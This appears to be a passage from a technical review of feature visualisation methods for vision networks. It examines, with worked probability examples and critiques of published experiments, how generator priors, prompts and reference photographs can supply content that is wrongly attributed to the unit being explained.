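To check the generator's role, Baek and colleagues also visualised the units by reverse correlation, which neuroscientists use to map what a neuron responds to. They presented 2,500 images bᵢ of soft-edged bright and dark blobs at random positions, multiplied each image by the unit's response to it, and added up the results:

P₁ = Σ s(bᵢ) · bᵢ

The sum gives more weight to blobs that excite the unit. If the unit were a simple weighted sum of pixels, P₁ would be approximately a blurred copy of its weights. But a real unit's response to a blob depends on what else is in the image. The researchers therefore added P₁ to 2,500 new blob images, calculated a second picture from the responses, and continued for 100 rounds.

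No part of this procedure was trained on photographs, yet the face-selective units again produced face-like pictures, so the generator's training data cannot be the only source of the faces. The blobs are still a weak prior, since they favour soft, rounded blotches. The layout shared by the blob pictures and the evolved ones is the part most likely to come from the unit, while detail that appears only in the evolved pictures may come from the generator.

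The blob pictures do not rule out the other two explanations. The units are the same hand-picked ones, and people tend to see faces in patterns like a few dark blotches on a pale background. Each round also builds on the previous picture, so a chance pattern from an early round could persist. Repeating the procedure with different random blobs would show how much of the picture stays the same.

The response data for this method are also puzzling. Baek and colleagues report that the blob pictures, too, excited the units more than faces did. But the difference from faces (p of about 0.0000015) is clearer than the difference from other objects (p = 0.03). These units respond less to other objects than to faces, so pictures that excite them more than faces do should exceed other objects by a wider margin. The tests were two-sided, so they could detect a difference in either direction. The p-values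 would make sense if the blob pictures excited the units less than faces did and slightly more than other objects did, which would make the pictures rough approximations of what the units prefer.

The researchers also used blobs to compare networks with different training. The face-selective unit's picture had a clear face layout when they added face images to the training set, and a disrupted one when they trained the network on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces. Both cases used the same visualisation method, so the difference must come from the networks or from which units passed the selection test. Training without faces also made the selected units less face-selective than those in untrained networks.

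### Comparing units under one generator

The other units give the best evidence of how much the generator contributed. With the same generator, flower-selective units produced flower-like pictures, and units with no preference produced pictures that differed from those for face-selective units. If the generator or the search put a face into every picture, the pictures for these other units would have had faces too.

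The tilted distribution shows why this comparison works. Suppose one generator, with prior p(x), supplies pictures for a face unit and a flower unit at the same guidance strength. Dividing one distribution by the other gives

q_face(x) / q_flower(x) = exp( β · (s_face(x) − s_flower(x)) ) · Z_flower / Z_face

The prior p(x) is the same in both distributions and cancels when we compare them, so any systematic difference between the two units' pictures has to come from the scores, as it did for the ordinary and blurred cardoons. XDream searches for a high-scoring image rather than sampling from this distribution, but the reasoning still holds if both units use the same generator and search settings.

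The cancellation applies to one image at a time. How often faces appear in each unit's pictures still depends on how readily the generator produces them. A generator can also turn a unit's response to a crude pattern into a picture of a detailed object. It might produce a furry dog's face for a unit that responds most to two dark patches above a third, and a daisy for one that responds most to a dark centre with a pale surround. The comparison would correctly show that the units differ, but the generator would have added the fur and petals.

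A unit that doesn't prefer any of the tested classes is also an imperfect baseline, because it may strongly prefer something else. A prior-only baseline for XDream would run the same genetic algorithm with random numbers in place of the unit's responses.

Baek and colleagues measured face-likeness with a face-configuration index, the average pixel-by-pixel correlation between a unit's picture and 200 images of faces. Face units scored higher than units selective for hands, horns, flowers or chairs, with both the blobs and the generator. This supports the impression that the pictures differ, but the researchers had also used those 200 faces to select the units, and different faces would have made the measurement more independent. The index also captures only the rough arrangement of light and dark, and doesn't measure whether a person would see a face.

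In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge pictures that XDream had evolved for neurons in monkeys. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and were not told which neuron it came from. Some said whether it contained a face, and others rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5. As a control, the researchers had the generator redraw photographs of faces as closely as it could.

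| Images | Participants who saw a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |

The redrawn photographs show that the generator can draw a recognisable face, so its limits do not explain why few people saw faces in the evolved pictures. Those pictures excited the face neurons about as strongly as real faces did. Pictures evolved for face neurons were still more face-like than those evolved for other neurons, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

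These neurons belonged to animals with years of visual experience, so the percentages do not carry over to a random AlexNet, but they do show that a single picture is weak evidence. A participant was only about 1.7 times as likely to see a face in a picture evolved for a face neuron as in one evolved for another neuron. If the two kinds of neuron were equally likely beforehand, seeing a face in one picture would raise the probability that it came from a face neuron to only about 63%. Bardon and colleagues could establish the difference because they had 39 pictures from face neurons and 47 from other neurons, all made by the same method.

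## Changing, weakening or removing the prior

Comparing a face unit with a flower unit keeps the generator fixed and changes the score. A researcher can also keep the unit fixed and visualise it with another generator (a prior swap), vary the guidance strength β, or switch off the explained network to see what the generator produces on its own (the prior-only baseline). In the formula for the tilted distribution, a swap replaces the prior p, and the baseline sets β to zero.

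### Swapping the generator

If one unit guides two generators, A and B, at the same strength, the score cancels:

q_A(x) / q_B(x) = p_A(x) / p_B(x) · Z_B / Z_A

Any systematic difference between the two sets of pictures therefore comes from the generators. Swapping generators is a good way to show what a generator adds, but finding the unit's contribution takes another step. Suppose that without guidance, generator A puts 77% of its lawn mowers on grass and generator B only 23%. With β = 1, the shares are as follows.

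| | A, unguided | A, guided | B, unguided | B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass does not affect the score | 77% | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| Grass adds 1 to the score | 77% | 90% | 23% | 45% |

The guided shares differ widely between the generators in both rows. From the guided pictures alone, someone might conclude in either case that the lawn comes from the generator. The unit's effect appears in the change from unguided to guided. If grass adds 1 to the score, guidance multiplies the odds of grass by about 2.7 with both generators, and if grass has no effect, the odds stay the same. A swap therefore needs an unguided baseline for each generator, and the change in odds should be the same for both.

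This calculation assumes the same β for both generators. Experimenters often match the activation instead of β. A generator that rarely produces what the unit prefers then needs stronger guidance than the other, so the score no longer cancels.

Xiao and Kreiman swapped generators when they evaluated XDream, the trial-and-error search that Baek and colleagues used for their face units. They tried generators trained to invert different layers of AlexNet, and several performed equally well. They also retrained the fc6 generator on Places, a dataset of mainly scene photographs. The retrained generator reached activations similar to those of the ImageNet generator, both for CaffeNet and for a network of the same design trained on Places.

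These results show that XDream does not need a generator matched to the network. They are little help with attribution, because two pictures can excite a unit equally and show different things, even when both come from the same generator. When Xiao and Kreiman restarted the search from ten different sets of random codes, the final activation typically changed by less than 10%, but the images differed. When they blended the codes of two such images, the halfway image excited units in CaffeNet's last layers less than either original did, so the two images were not small variations on one solution.

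Zhou and colleagues provide a more dramatic example. While guiding their diffusion model with a DINOv3 feature, they added a second objective that rewarded resemblance to a description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for resemblance rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the pictures changed completely. Rewarding closeness to a reference photograph had a similar effect. They present this as a warning against mixing other goals into a visualisation, but mathematically it is also a prior swap. If f(x) is the second objective and η its weight, the samples follow

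q(x) ∝ [ p(x) · exp(ηf(x)) ] · exp(βs(x))

and the bracket is simply a different prior. A prior that favours sharks can therefore produce sharks at full activation for a feature that has nothing to do with them.

An unusually low activation is more informative, because it suggests that the search failed to find what the unit responds to most strongly. In two of the networks that Xiao and Kreiman tested, XDream's images did not activate early-layer units significantly more than the best of 10,000 random photographs did. The cause may be the generator or the search, but in either case the resulting images are a poor guide to the unit.

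### Generators with different habits

Swapping generators reveals more when their biases differ. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* compares DeePSim, the family of generators used in XDream, with BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. It measures how far each generator's images are from ImageNet photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and spreads of the features an image-recognition network computes for two sets of images. The distance was 10 for BigGAN and 197 for DeePSim. But DeePSim reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to produce something object-like whatever the target was.

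The more realistic generator, BigGAN, was thus the less flexible one. An object in a BigGAN picture is weak evidence that the unit responds to objects, since BigGAN produces them anyway. An object in a DeePSim picture is stronger evidence, because DeePSim tends to produce abstract textures.

The researchers then used neurons in monkeys' visual cortex to guide both generators. The search worked better with BigGAN and worse with DeePSim in higher visual areas than in lower ones. However, both generators produced similar local features for a given neuron. Those shared features are more likely to reflect the neuron's contribution than the whole objects that BigGAN builds around them. The researchers first had to adjust the size of the search steps for BigGAN, so even a careful swap of generators may change other parts of the method.

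Zhou and colleagues made a more extreme swap, visualising their 100 random DINOv3 features again with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They scored the pictures with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of how good an image looks.

| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS, ImageNet generator | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS, faces-only generator | 0.479 | 6.74 |
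| MACO | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.326 | 6.75 |

They conclude from the fall in QualiCLIP that a narrow prior can distort the samples and make the explanations worse. That is very likely true, but these scores cannot establish it. Neither QualiCLIP nor NRQM measures whether an image matches the feature, so a generator that returned the same high-quality portrait for all 100 features would score well on both. NRQM hardly changed, and the faces-only generator scored better on both measures than MACO, which has no generator and could in principle show a candle or a tennis court.

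To test faithfulness, one would report the activation the faces-only generator reached for each feature, and ask people to match its pictures to photographs that excite the same feature. A feature for mesh textures might produce a veil or a hairnet, which would be a recognisable trace of the feature despite a very unsuitable prior. If the feature instead produced an ordinary face with low activation, the picture would show only that this generator cannot produce mesh.

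### Generators trained on the same photographs

Two generators trained on the same photographs don't provide independent evidence about a unit, even when their images agree. Most mowers in those photographs are on lawns, so both generators will draw lawns under mowers, whatever the unit responds to.

In the lawn-mower example, one guided mower picture with grass from generator A raises the probability that grass adds 1 to the score from 50% to 54%. If generator B has the same habits as A, a grass picture from B raises it to 58%, no more than another grass picture from A would. If B puts only 23% of its unguided mowers on grass, its guided picture is almost twice as likely to show grass if grass adds 1 to the score than if it doesn't, and the probability rises to 70%.

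Using a different collection of photographs helps only if the collections differ in the relevant respect. Places and ImageNet contain different images, but both include photographs of people mowing lawns. The two fc6 generators in XDream also have the same architecture and training method, so they may share defects.

A generator with very different training data may be unable to draw the object at all, as the faces-only model shows. A better second generator for the mower would be trained on the same photographs, but with the mowers cut out and pasted onto gravel, carpet and snow. It could still draw mowers, but its training would not have taught it to put them on lawns.

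### Varying the guidance strength

The second experiment uses one generator and one unit, and changes β. Zhou and colleagues did this for feature 81, whose pictures suggest heart shapes. They generated 2,000 unguided pictures as a reference, a separate unguided set, and 2,000 guided pictures at each of several strengths. They measured each set's distance from the reference with the kernel inception distance (KID). Like FID, KID uses features from an image-recognition network. It then compares pictures in pairs:

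KID = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 · average similarity between the sets

In the standard version of KID, the similarity of two pictures with feature lists a and b of length d is (a·b/d + 1)³. If both sets of pictures come from the same distribution, KID is close to zero.

| Pictures | Mean activation | KID from unguided reference |
|---|---|---|
| Second unguided set | 0.001 | 0.32 |
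| Weakest guidance | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.28 | 49.5 |
| Strongest guidance | 16.17 | 64.7 |

KID values are often multiplied by a constant, and the scale here is unstated, so these values are best compared with one another. The KID between two unguided sets, which differ only by chance, is 0.32. Even the weakest guidance produced a distance about ninety times as large, which rules out that EnergyDPS returns ordinary samples regardless of the feature.

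The rise itself says nothing particular about feature 81, because the theory predicts a rise for almost any score. For the tilted distribution, the divergence from the prior is KL(q‖p) = βm − log Z, where m is the average score. Differentiating with respect to β, and using the fact that log Z grows at the rate m, gives

dKL/dm = β

The divergence therefore increases with the average score whenever β is positive and the score is not constant. This is true for a heart detector, a unit with random weights and a score that counts blue pixels.

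KID measures something different from KL, so it need not follow the same curve. It rose by about 4.8 per unit of activation up to an activation of 10.28 and by only 2.6 per unit after that, whereas the ideal KL curve gets steeper. Perhaps the guided pictures already had so little in common with the unguided ones that further changes barely raised KID. KID also increases when the pictures lose variety or when strong guidance damages them, for instance by distorting the colours. It combines these causes into one number, although they have different implications for what the unit contributes.

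A curve for a random unit would help separate the effect of guidance from the effect of learned content. The researcher would rescale the random unit's scores, as in the weight randomisation test, and draw pictures at comparable strengths. If these pictures also ended up at a KID of 50 from the reference, that distance could not be a sign of learned content. The distance between the two guided sets is a more useful measurement. If pictures guided by feature 81 and by the random unit were far from the reference but close to each other, guidance itself would have caused most of the shift. A second learned feature makes an equally good comparison.

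Varying β is also useful for tracking a single property. If grass changes the score by a fixed amount δ in every mower picture, then

log odds of grass at strength β = log odds at β = 0 + βδ

The starting value comes from the generator and the slope from the unit. The table shows the share of mower pictures that contain grass, for a generator that puts 77% of its mowers on grass when unguided.

| Guidance strength β | Grass has no effect | Grass adds 1 | Grass subtracts 1 |
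|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 1 | 77% | 90% | 55% |
| 2 | 77% | 96% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 99% | 14% |

At β = 1, most of the mowers stand on grass in all three columns, even though in one of them the unit responds less when grass is present. A single guidance strength may therefore not distinguish the three cases, but the trend across strengths does. Real scores will not follow the straight line exactly, because the effect of grass probably depends on the rest of the picture, and guided diffusion only approximates the tilted distribution. But if the share of mowers on grass stays level as guidance grows, that is good evidence that the generator supplies the grass.

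### What the generator draws on its own

The third experiment removes the network being explained but keeps everything else the same, including the random seeds. Keeping the seeds matters because a generator can produce a memorable image that has nothing to do with any unit.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* reports such a case. To visualise channels inside a diffusion model, the researchers first tried to make the model generate suitable starting images by adding to a channel's activation. At a low setting, channel 5 seemed to produce a house. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed, so the researchers dismissed it as an artefact. If they had looked only at channel 5, they might have reported that it detects houses.

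An unguided set is less helpful for a feature that is rarely active. In the second unguided set for feature 81, the mean activation of 0.001 would total about 2.5 over 2,000 pictures, which is less than the average for a single picture under the weakest guidance. The set therefore contains almost nothing that activates the feature strongly. It can show what the generator usually draws in general, but not what it usually draws around a heart.

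There are two ways round this. One is to obtain the object without using the unit, for example by asking a class-conditional generator for lawn mowers and counting how many stand on grass. The other is to measure the share of grass at several guidance strengths that do yield mowers, then extend the straight line above back to β = 0. This estimate relies on the assumption that grass has a constant effect, but it doesn't require any mowers generated without guidance.

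Researchers who reconstruct images from brain activity face a similar difficulty. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa et al., 2024) examines methods that predict features from brain scans and pass them to a text-to-image diffusion model. The methods performed worse on a second dataset, designed so that the training and test images shared no categories. In the original dataset, the training and test images fell into the same limited range of clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues argue that the photo-like reconstructions may largely combine recognition of a familiar category with detail that the generator invents.

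### Fixing the frequencies instead of using a generator

Some researchers avoid the problem of attribution by doing without a generator. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, argue that one cannot separate a generator's contribution from that of the explained network. Their alternative, MACO, builds on the fact that any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of natural images and adjusts only the phases:

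φ* = arg max over φ of the average of s( τ( F⁻¹( r·e^{iφ} ) ) )

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The average is over random transformations τ, which crop the image and add noise. The method varies phase because, in experiments, people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude.

The remaining prior is much weaker than a generator. The magnitudes don't associate mowers with grass, so grass in a MACO picture cannot come from a learned association between the two in the prior. But fixing the magnitudes still fixes the average similarity between pixels a given distance apart, so every MACO picture has the same overall smoothness. MACO could draw a striped patch, but it could never produce an image made entirely of regular stripes, because such an image concentrates its strength in a few waves. Fel and colleagues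 acknowledge that an informative visualisation may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, particularly if the network relies on a spurious feature.

The transformations are part of the prior too. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops for FlexiViT, an image classifier, the average class output rose from about 5 to 8. When they also removed the noise, it rose to nearly 12, but the pictures became less like ImageNet photographs as the transformations were removed. With both transformations, MACO thus produces more readable pictures but reaches less than half of the attainable output.

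They also tested whether the pictures help people predict the network's behaviour. The 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and guessed which copy would excite a class output more. People who had seen MACO pictures guessed more accurately than people who had seen pictures made with the method of Olah and colleagues. The second group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualisation. This test is more relevant than image quality because the correct answer depends on the network.

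Results with MACO vary widely. Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the pictures it made for one version of ResNet-50. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) applied it to another version, which itself recognised the intended class in only 29% of the pictures at a width of 224 pixels and 2% at 1,024 pixels, so size and implementation evidently matter. Zhou and colleagues describe the MACO in their comparisons as a search that adjusts pixels directly, which is not the method Fel and colleagues published. If this description is accurate, their results show that EnergyDPS makes clearer pictures than a pixel search, but not how it compares with the published method.

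### Photographs as the prior

VITAL has no generator either, but its prior is much stronger. It adjusts a new image until the activations in several layers of the explained network have the same distribution as they do for about 50 reference photographs, rather than maximising a unit's activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the new image and those of the photographs, then reduces the differences between values of the same rank. Since sorting discards position, the image has to contain the same features as the photographs in the same amounts, but they can be in different places.

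VITAL's pictures are far more recognisable than MACO's. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, identified the class of 67% of VITAL's pictures for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues share the objection to generators, but their reference photographs raise the same question. If the photographs show mowers on lawns, the lawns activate grass features, and the new image has to reproduce those activations.

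To visualise a class output, the basic version of VITAL uses the class label to select photographs, then makes a picture that matches their activations in the earlier layers. It doesn't use the output's score, so randomising the weights that connect the last of those layers to the "lawn mower" output, for example, would leave the picture unchanged. The picture shows what the network represents when given photographs of mowers, including anything that doesn't affect the mower output.

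Görgün and colleagues recognise the problem, giving the example of grass, which appears with birds but is irrelevant to a unit for beaks. For units inside the network, they multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they estimate by passing the unit's score back through the layers. This brings the unit into the calculation and removes some of the background. When they applied this weighting to the output for agaric, a mushroom, the picture kept only the cap and the colour of the spores. The result then depends on the method for estimating relevance, which also needs testing. One alternative they tried is guided backpropagation, whose saliency maps had hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights.

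They also effectively swapped the prior by adding photographs from outside the class to the reference set, and visualised the same class outputs of a ResNet-50.

| Photographs from outside the class | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The explained network classified almost every picture correctly throughout, while CLIP recognised fewer and fewer. The photographs had changed what the pictures showed, but someone who checked the pictures only against the explained network would have missed the change.

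### When the explained network is the generator

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* uses the same model, a version of the text-to-image system Stable Diffusion 1.5, as both the network to explain and the source of the prior. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the researchers make the starting image much as they did for the channels, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to one layer's activations. They then run 100 steps of gradient ascent to raise the feature's activation. When they started from random noise instead, they ended up with noise for every feature they tried.

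Two of the usual controls are unavailable when the diffusion model is both the generator and the network being studied. Swapping in another diffusion model would change the features too, and randomising the weights would destroy the generator along with the feature. The generator's tendencies are also part of what the researchers want to explain, so it makes little sense to treat them as contamination. The remaining question is whether the content comes from the chosen feature or from the rest of the model.

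Comparing the starting image with the final one partly separates the network's contribution from the generator's. For one feature, the final images showed strokes running from top left to bottom right with every seed and at every denoising stage tested. The starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the shared diagonal must have appeared during the ascent, when the feature's activation mainly drove the changes. That activation reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. Another feature produced human figures at two denoising stages, but at a third it produced a plain image much like the starting one, with an activation of only 1.8. That image reflects the starting image more than the feature.

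A feature is harder to judge when its starting image already contains the content, as may happen with the study's rose feature. Swapping the starting images would be a simple test. If the ascent for the rose feature still produces roses when started from an image made for the cable feature, the feature's activation is enough to produce them. If it produces cables, the starting image determined the result.

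## Diffusion models steered through text

A text-to-image model can also serve as the generator for visualising a separate network. A researcher can search for a prompt that makes the model draw what excites a unit in that network, and the model fills in the rest of the picture. The prompt then becomes another source of content. If the best prompt mentions a lawn mower, the model will usually draw a lawn too, whether or not the unit responds to grass.

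### Searching for a prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, search for a soft prompt. A text-to-image model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before it draws anything. In a soft prompt, some of these lists are free to vary and need not match any real word. If G(z, t) is the image that the model draws from noise z and prompt t, the search looks for

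t* = arg max over t of the average of s(G(z, t)) over random z

At each step, the method generates an image from fresh noise, computes the unit's score and backpropagates it through the diffusion model to the prompt. The noise changes each time so that the prompt works for many images instead of suiting one noise sample, and the result is a distribution to sample from. Pennisi and colleagues don't penalise unnatural images because they rely on the diffusion model for realism.

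Their examples include images that maximise the "padlock" output of an ImageNet classifier but show a wooden pattern and no padlock. This suggests that the classifier relies on the wood that padlocks are often attached to. Confirming this would require testing the classifier on photographs of wood without padlocks.

Pennisi and colleagues also automate the search for spurious features, which respond to something other than the class object. They optimise a prompt for the feature and the class output together, draw ten images, and use a segmentation model to measure how much of each image the object covers. If the average coverage is below a threshold, they call the feature spurious. They reason that a spurious feature can produce a high class output by itself, so the object need not appear. But the diffusion model may draw the object anyway. If the model tends to put a sled in pictures of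 huskies on snow, a snow feature for the class "dogsled" could be mistaken for a sled feature.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the soft prompt with real words. It starts from a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …", with up to six blanks, which BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills in. The search adjusts a single list of 768 numbers placed in front of the sentence, which changes the words BERT predicts. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, the classifier scores the image, and the gradient passes back through every stage to the list.

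That gradient proved too weak on its own, so DEXTER also records the word with the best average score so far for each blank and rewards BERT for choosing it again. The finished prompt is readable, but two models besides the classifier also affect the picture. BERT influences which words the search tries, and Stable Diffusion determines what they look like.

### How much the optimised prompt adds

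Carnemolla and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on 30 ImageNet classes. For 15 of the classes, people had labelled all five of the classifier's most important features as spurious. For the other 15, they had labelled all five as core, meaning part of the object. The researchers drew 100 images for each class and prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
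|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43% | 86% | 65% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% | 60% |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% | 75% |

The class name is a useful baseline because the classifier has no influence on it. For core classes it does almost as well as DEXTER, so the classifier recognising a DEXTER tiger is little evidence that the search contributed anything to the picture. DEXTER's advantage comes from the spurious classes, where results vary so much between classes that the 20-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The DiffExplainer row uses captions instead of the soft prompts, so it is not a fair measure of that method.

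For hidden features, Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 people to compare generated images with heatmaps of the regions that excite each feature in photographs. People more often saw a match in meaning or context with DEXTER, and a match in shape, colour or texture with DiffExplainer. This fits how the methods differ, since real words keep DEXTER close to things that have names, whereas DiffExplainer's soft prompts can lead to abstract patterns.

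### Tests on known dataset biases

The Waterbirds dataset was built so that most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A classifier trained on it is likely to learn the backgrounds, so the dataset is a natural planted-feature test. DEXTER searched for single words that excite each output, without access to the training images. For land birds it found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for water birds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor".

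None of these words names a bird. Both outputs used the same BERT and Stable Diffusion, so apart from chance, the difference between the lists must come from the classifier. But the effect may be indirect, because a picture of a lake may contain ducks, and a classifier that recognised ducks and ignored water would then also favour "lake". Checking whether the lake pictures contain birds would help to distinguish these explanations, as would running the same search on a classifier trained with randomly assigned backgrounds.

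The result for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is ambiguous in the same way. Few of the blonde people in the dataset are men, and the words DEXTER produced for the "blonde" output were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". The classifier may have learned to associate women with blonde hair, or Stable Diffusion may draw blonde hair more often on women, in which case "woman" raises the score because the generated images contain more blonde hair.

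Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to divide the training images into groups, such as land birds on water, and retrained the classifiers to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group was 91.3% for CelebA and 90.5% for Waterbirds, compared with 47.7% and 62.6% after ordinary training. An existing method that takes its keywords from captions of misclassified photographs reached 90.4% and 90.7%. The words are clearly useful for this, but they only need to match the backgrounds to sort the images well, regardless of how they came to excite the classifier.

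A further test did include a control without the bias. The researchers trained one classifier on FairFaces, a dataset of faces, to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. They trained the control classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each group. For each age group, DEXTER produced 50 images that the classifier being tested assigned to that group. A language model then captioned the images and wrote a report on possible biases.

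People gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5 for identifying the presence or absence of gender bias, but they knew beforehand which classifier was biased. The reports on the biased classifier do mention too many men among the young and too many women among the old, but they also list biases that nobody planted. For example, the report on the older group lists light skin and youthful features.

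The youthful faces may come from Stable Diffusion. If it draws young women by default, the biased classifier could put them in the older group because they are women. A language model that sees only captions cannot distinguish the generator's default from the classifier's planted bias. Counting the women in each set of 50 images, and in 50 images drawn without the classifier, would be a more direct test than rating the reports.

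### Tests of DEXTER's robustness

Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the other models were biasing the result. They started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The classifier then recognised 76.8% of the images, against 75.4% with an ordinary start, so the outcome does not depend much on the first word. But BERT and Stable Diffusion have the same biases in both cases, so the test cannot detect, for example, whether Stable Diffusion adds a lawn to every image of a mower.

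In another test, the researchers added visual cues from DEXTER's reports to the class name. The average share of recognised images rose from 65% to 81%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 7 to 25 percentage points. Twenty classes improved, seven stayed the same and three got worse. They conclude that the cues reflect what the classifier uses.

Some of the gains may have arisen because the longer prompts helped Stable Diffusion draw the right object. The largest gain came from changing "a picture of a miniskirt" to "a picture of a miniskirt with women wearing miniskirts", which raised the share of recognised images from 19% to 100%. "A picture of a puck" yielded no recognised images, and mentioning ice hockey raised the share to 79%. These results show that the classifier recognises more of the pictures made with the added cue, but not that it responds to the cue itself.

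### The prompt bottleneck

Even a perfect search can only choose among the distributions that prompts call up. Zhou and colleagues call this limit the prompt information bottleneck. Let p be the diffusion model's distribution without a prompt and q the tilted distribution with the required average score. If r is the distribution for some prompt that also reaches this score, then

KL(r‖p) ≥ KL(q‖p) + KL(r‖q)

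This follows from the identity used to prove that q is the closest distribution to the prior. The last term is the penalty for using a prompt, and it is zero only if some prompt yields exactly q.

In the mower example, a search over prompts can exaggerate the unit's preference or hide it. When grass lowers the unit's score by 1, the tilted distribution at β = 1 has 55% of mowers on grass, against 77% without guidance. Suppose the rest are on gravel and the only available prompts are "lawn mower", which puts 77% on grass, and "lawn mower on gravel", which puts none there. Only the gravel prompt reaches the tilted distribution's average score, but its divergence from the prior is 1.47, compared with 0.12 for the tilted distribution, and it makes a moderate preference look absolute. If the search stops at "lawn mower", the viewer sees the generator's usual lawns and no sign that grass lowers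 the score.

The inequality holds for any limited set of distributions but does not determine how large the gap is. The gap may be small for a class output, whose label is a possible prompt. Zhou and colleagues expect it to be larger for hidden features, which may respond to a texture without a name or to several unrelated things. A soft prompt should also leave a smaller gap than real words do, since it can take values between and beyond those of real words.

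### A plausible picture that barely excites the unit

Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one sparse feature of DINOv3, number 9863, whose pictures suggest wings. DEXTER's best image had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached 14.7 (MACO), 15.8 (EnergyDPS) and 16.5 (DiffExplainer). They describe DEXTER's failures as plausible pictures that are not faithful to the feature, so a viewer who saw only the picture would have no reason to distrust it.

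They attribute the result to the bottleneck, but DiffExplainer also works through a text prompt, and it reached the highest activation of all. The problem must therefore lie in DEXTER's restriction to real words or in its search for them, rather than in the use of text itself. If the feature does respond to wings, there may be an ordinary word that excites it and that DEXTER failed to find. Prompting Stable Diffusion with "a picture of a wing" and measuring the activation would be an easy way to check. The search is delicate. In DEXTER's own evaluation, leaving out the record of good words reduced the share of recognised images from 75% to 12%.

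Over 100 random features, DiffExplainer reached an average activation of 15.3, close to EnergyDPS's 16.2, but Zhou and colleagues found that its images often showed different subjects from the photographs that activate the features most. Part of this mismatch may be due to the choice of generator. EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the source of those photographs, while DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion. These tests were also run by researchers promoting a competing method, and the DEXTER result comes from a single feature.

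### Equal activation, different pictures

A high activation is not enough to tell the network's contribution from the generator's either. When Zhou and colleagues also rewarded resemblance to a great white shark, the pictures changed markedly but the feature's activation barely changed. They used CLIP to measure how well each of their four pictures matched the shark prompt.

| Match with the shark prompt | Activation of the feature |
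|---|---|
| 4.2 | 16.8 |
| 10.1 | 16.7 |
| 31.3 | 17.7 |
| 40.8 | 16.1 |

The experiment used one prompt and a handful of pictures. Its text acted through an added score, whereas DiffExplainer and DEXTER use the diffusion model's prompt. But the fixed words in those methods' prompts can have a similar effect. Pennisi and colleagues suggest beginning a prompt with "the shape of" to investigate which shapes excite a feature, and the resulting pictures will emphasise shape even if the feature responds mainly to colour.

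### Adjusting more than the prompt

DiG-IN relies less on the prompt. Augustin and colleagues argue that finding a prompt that describes what excites a neuron is as hard as the original problem. Their method adjusts the starting noise along with the text, so it can change details that the prompt doesn't specify. It also allows a different text input and a different "null text" at each denoising step. The null text is an empty prompt that the model uses as a contrast to strengthen the effect of the real one. The search still starts from a text, so the images may keep some of what usually appears with that text.

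Their comparison of classifiers includes two controls that would be useful for text-steered visualisations in general. They searched for images that one classifier assigns to a class with high confidence and another does not. The search began with Stable Diffusion's picture for "a photograph of" the class, which shows what the prompt produces before the classifiers influence it. When they compared a CLIP-based classifier with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the pictures changed into waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron" and spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon".

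Augustin and colleagues then looked for real photographs that fit these descriptions, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. The diffusion model did not generate those photographs, so the finding for these classes no longer depends on it, though there are only a few examples.

### Report the activation, then remove content

Anyone who publishes a text-steered picture should at least report its activation alongside the activations for the photographs that excite the unit most and for pictures from a plain prompt. DEXTER's picture for feature 9863 would have failed this comparison. For class outputs, the raw score is more informative than the share of images the classifier recognises, because that share cannot show differences once it reaches 100%.

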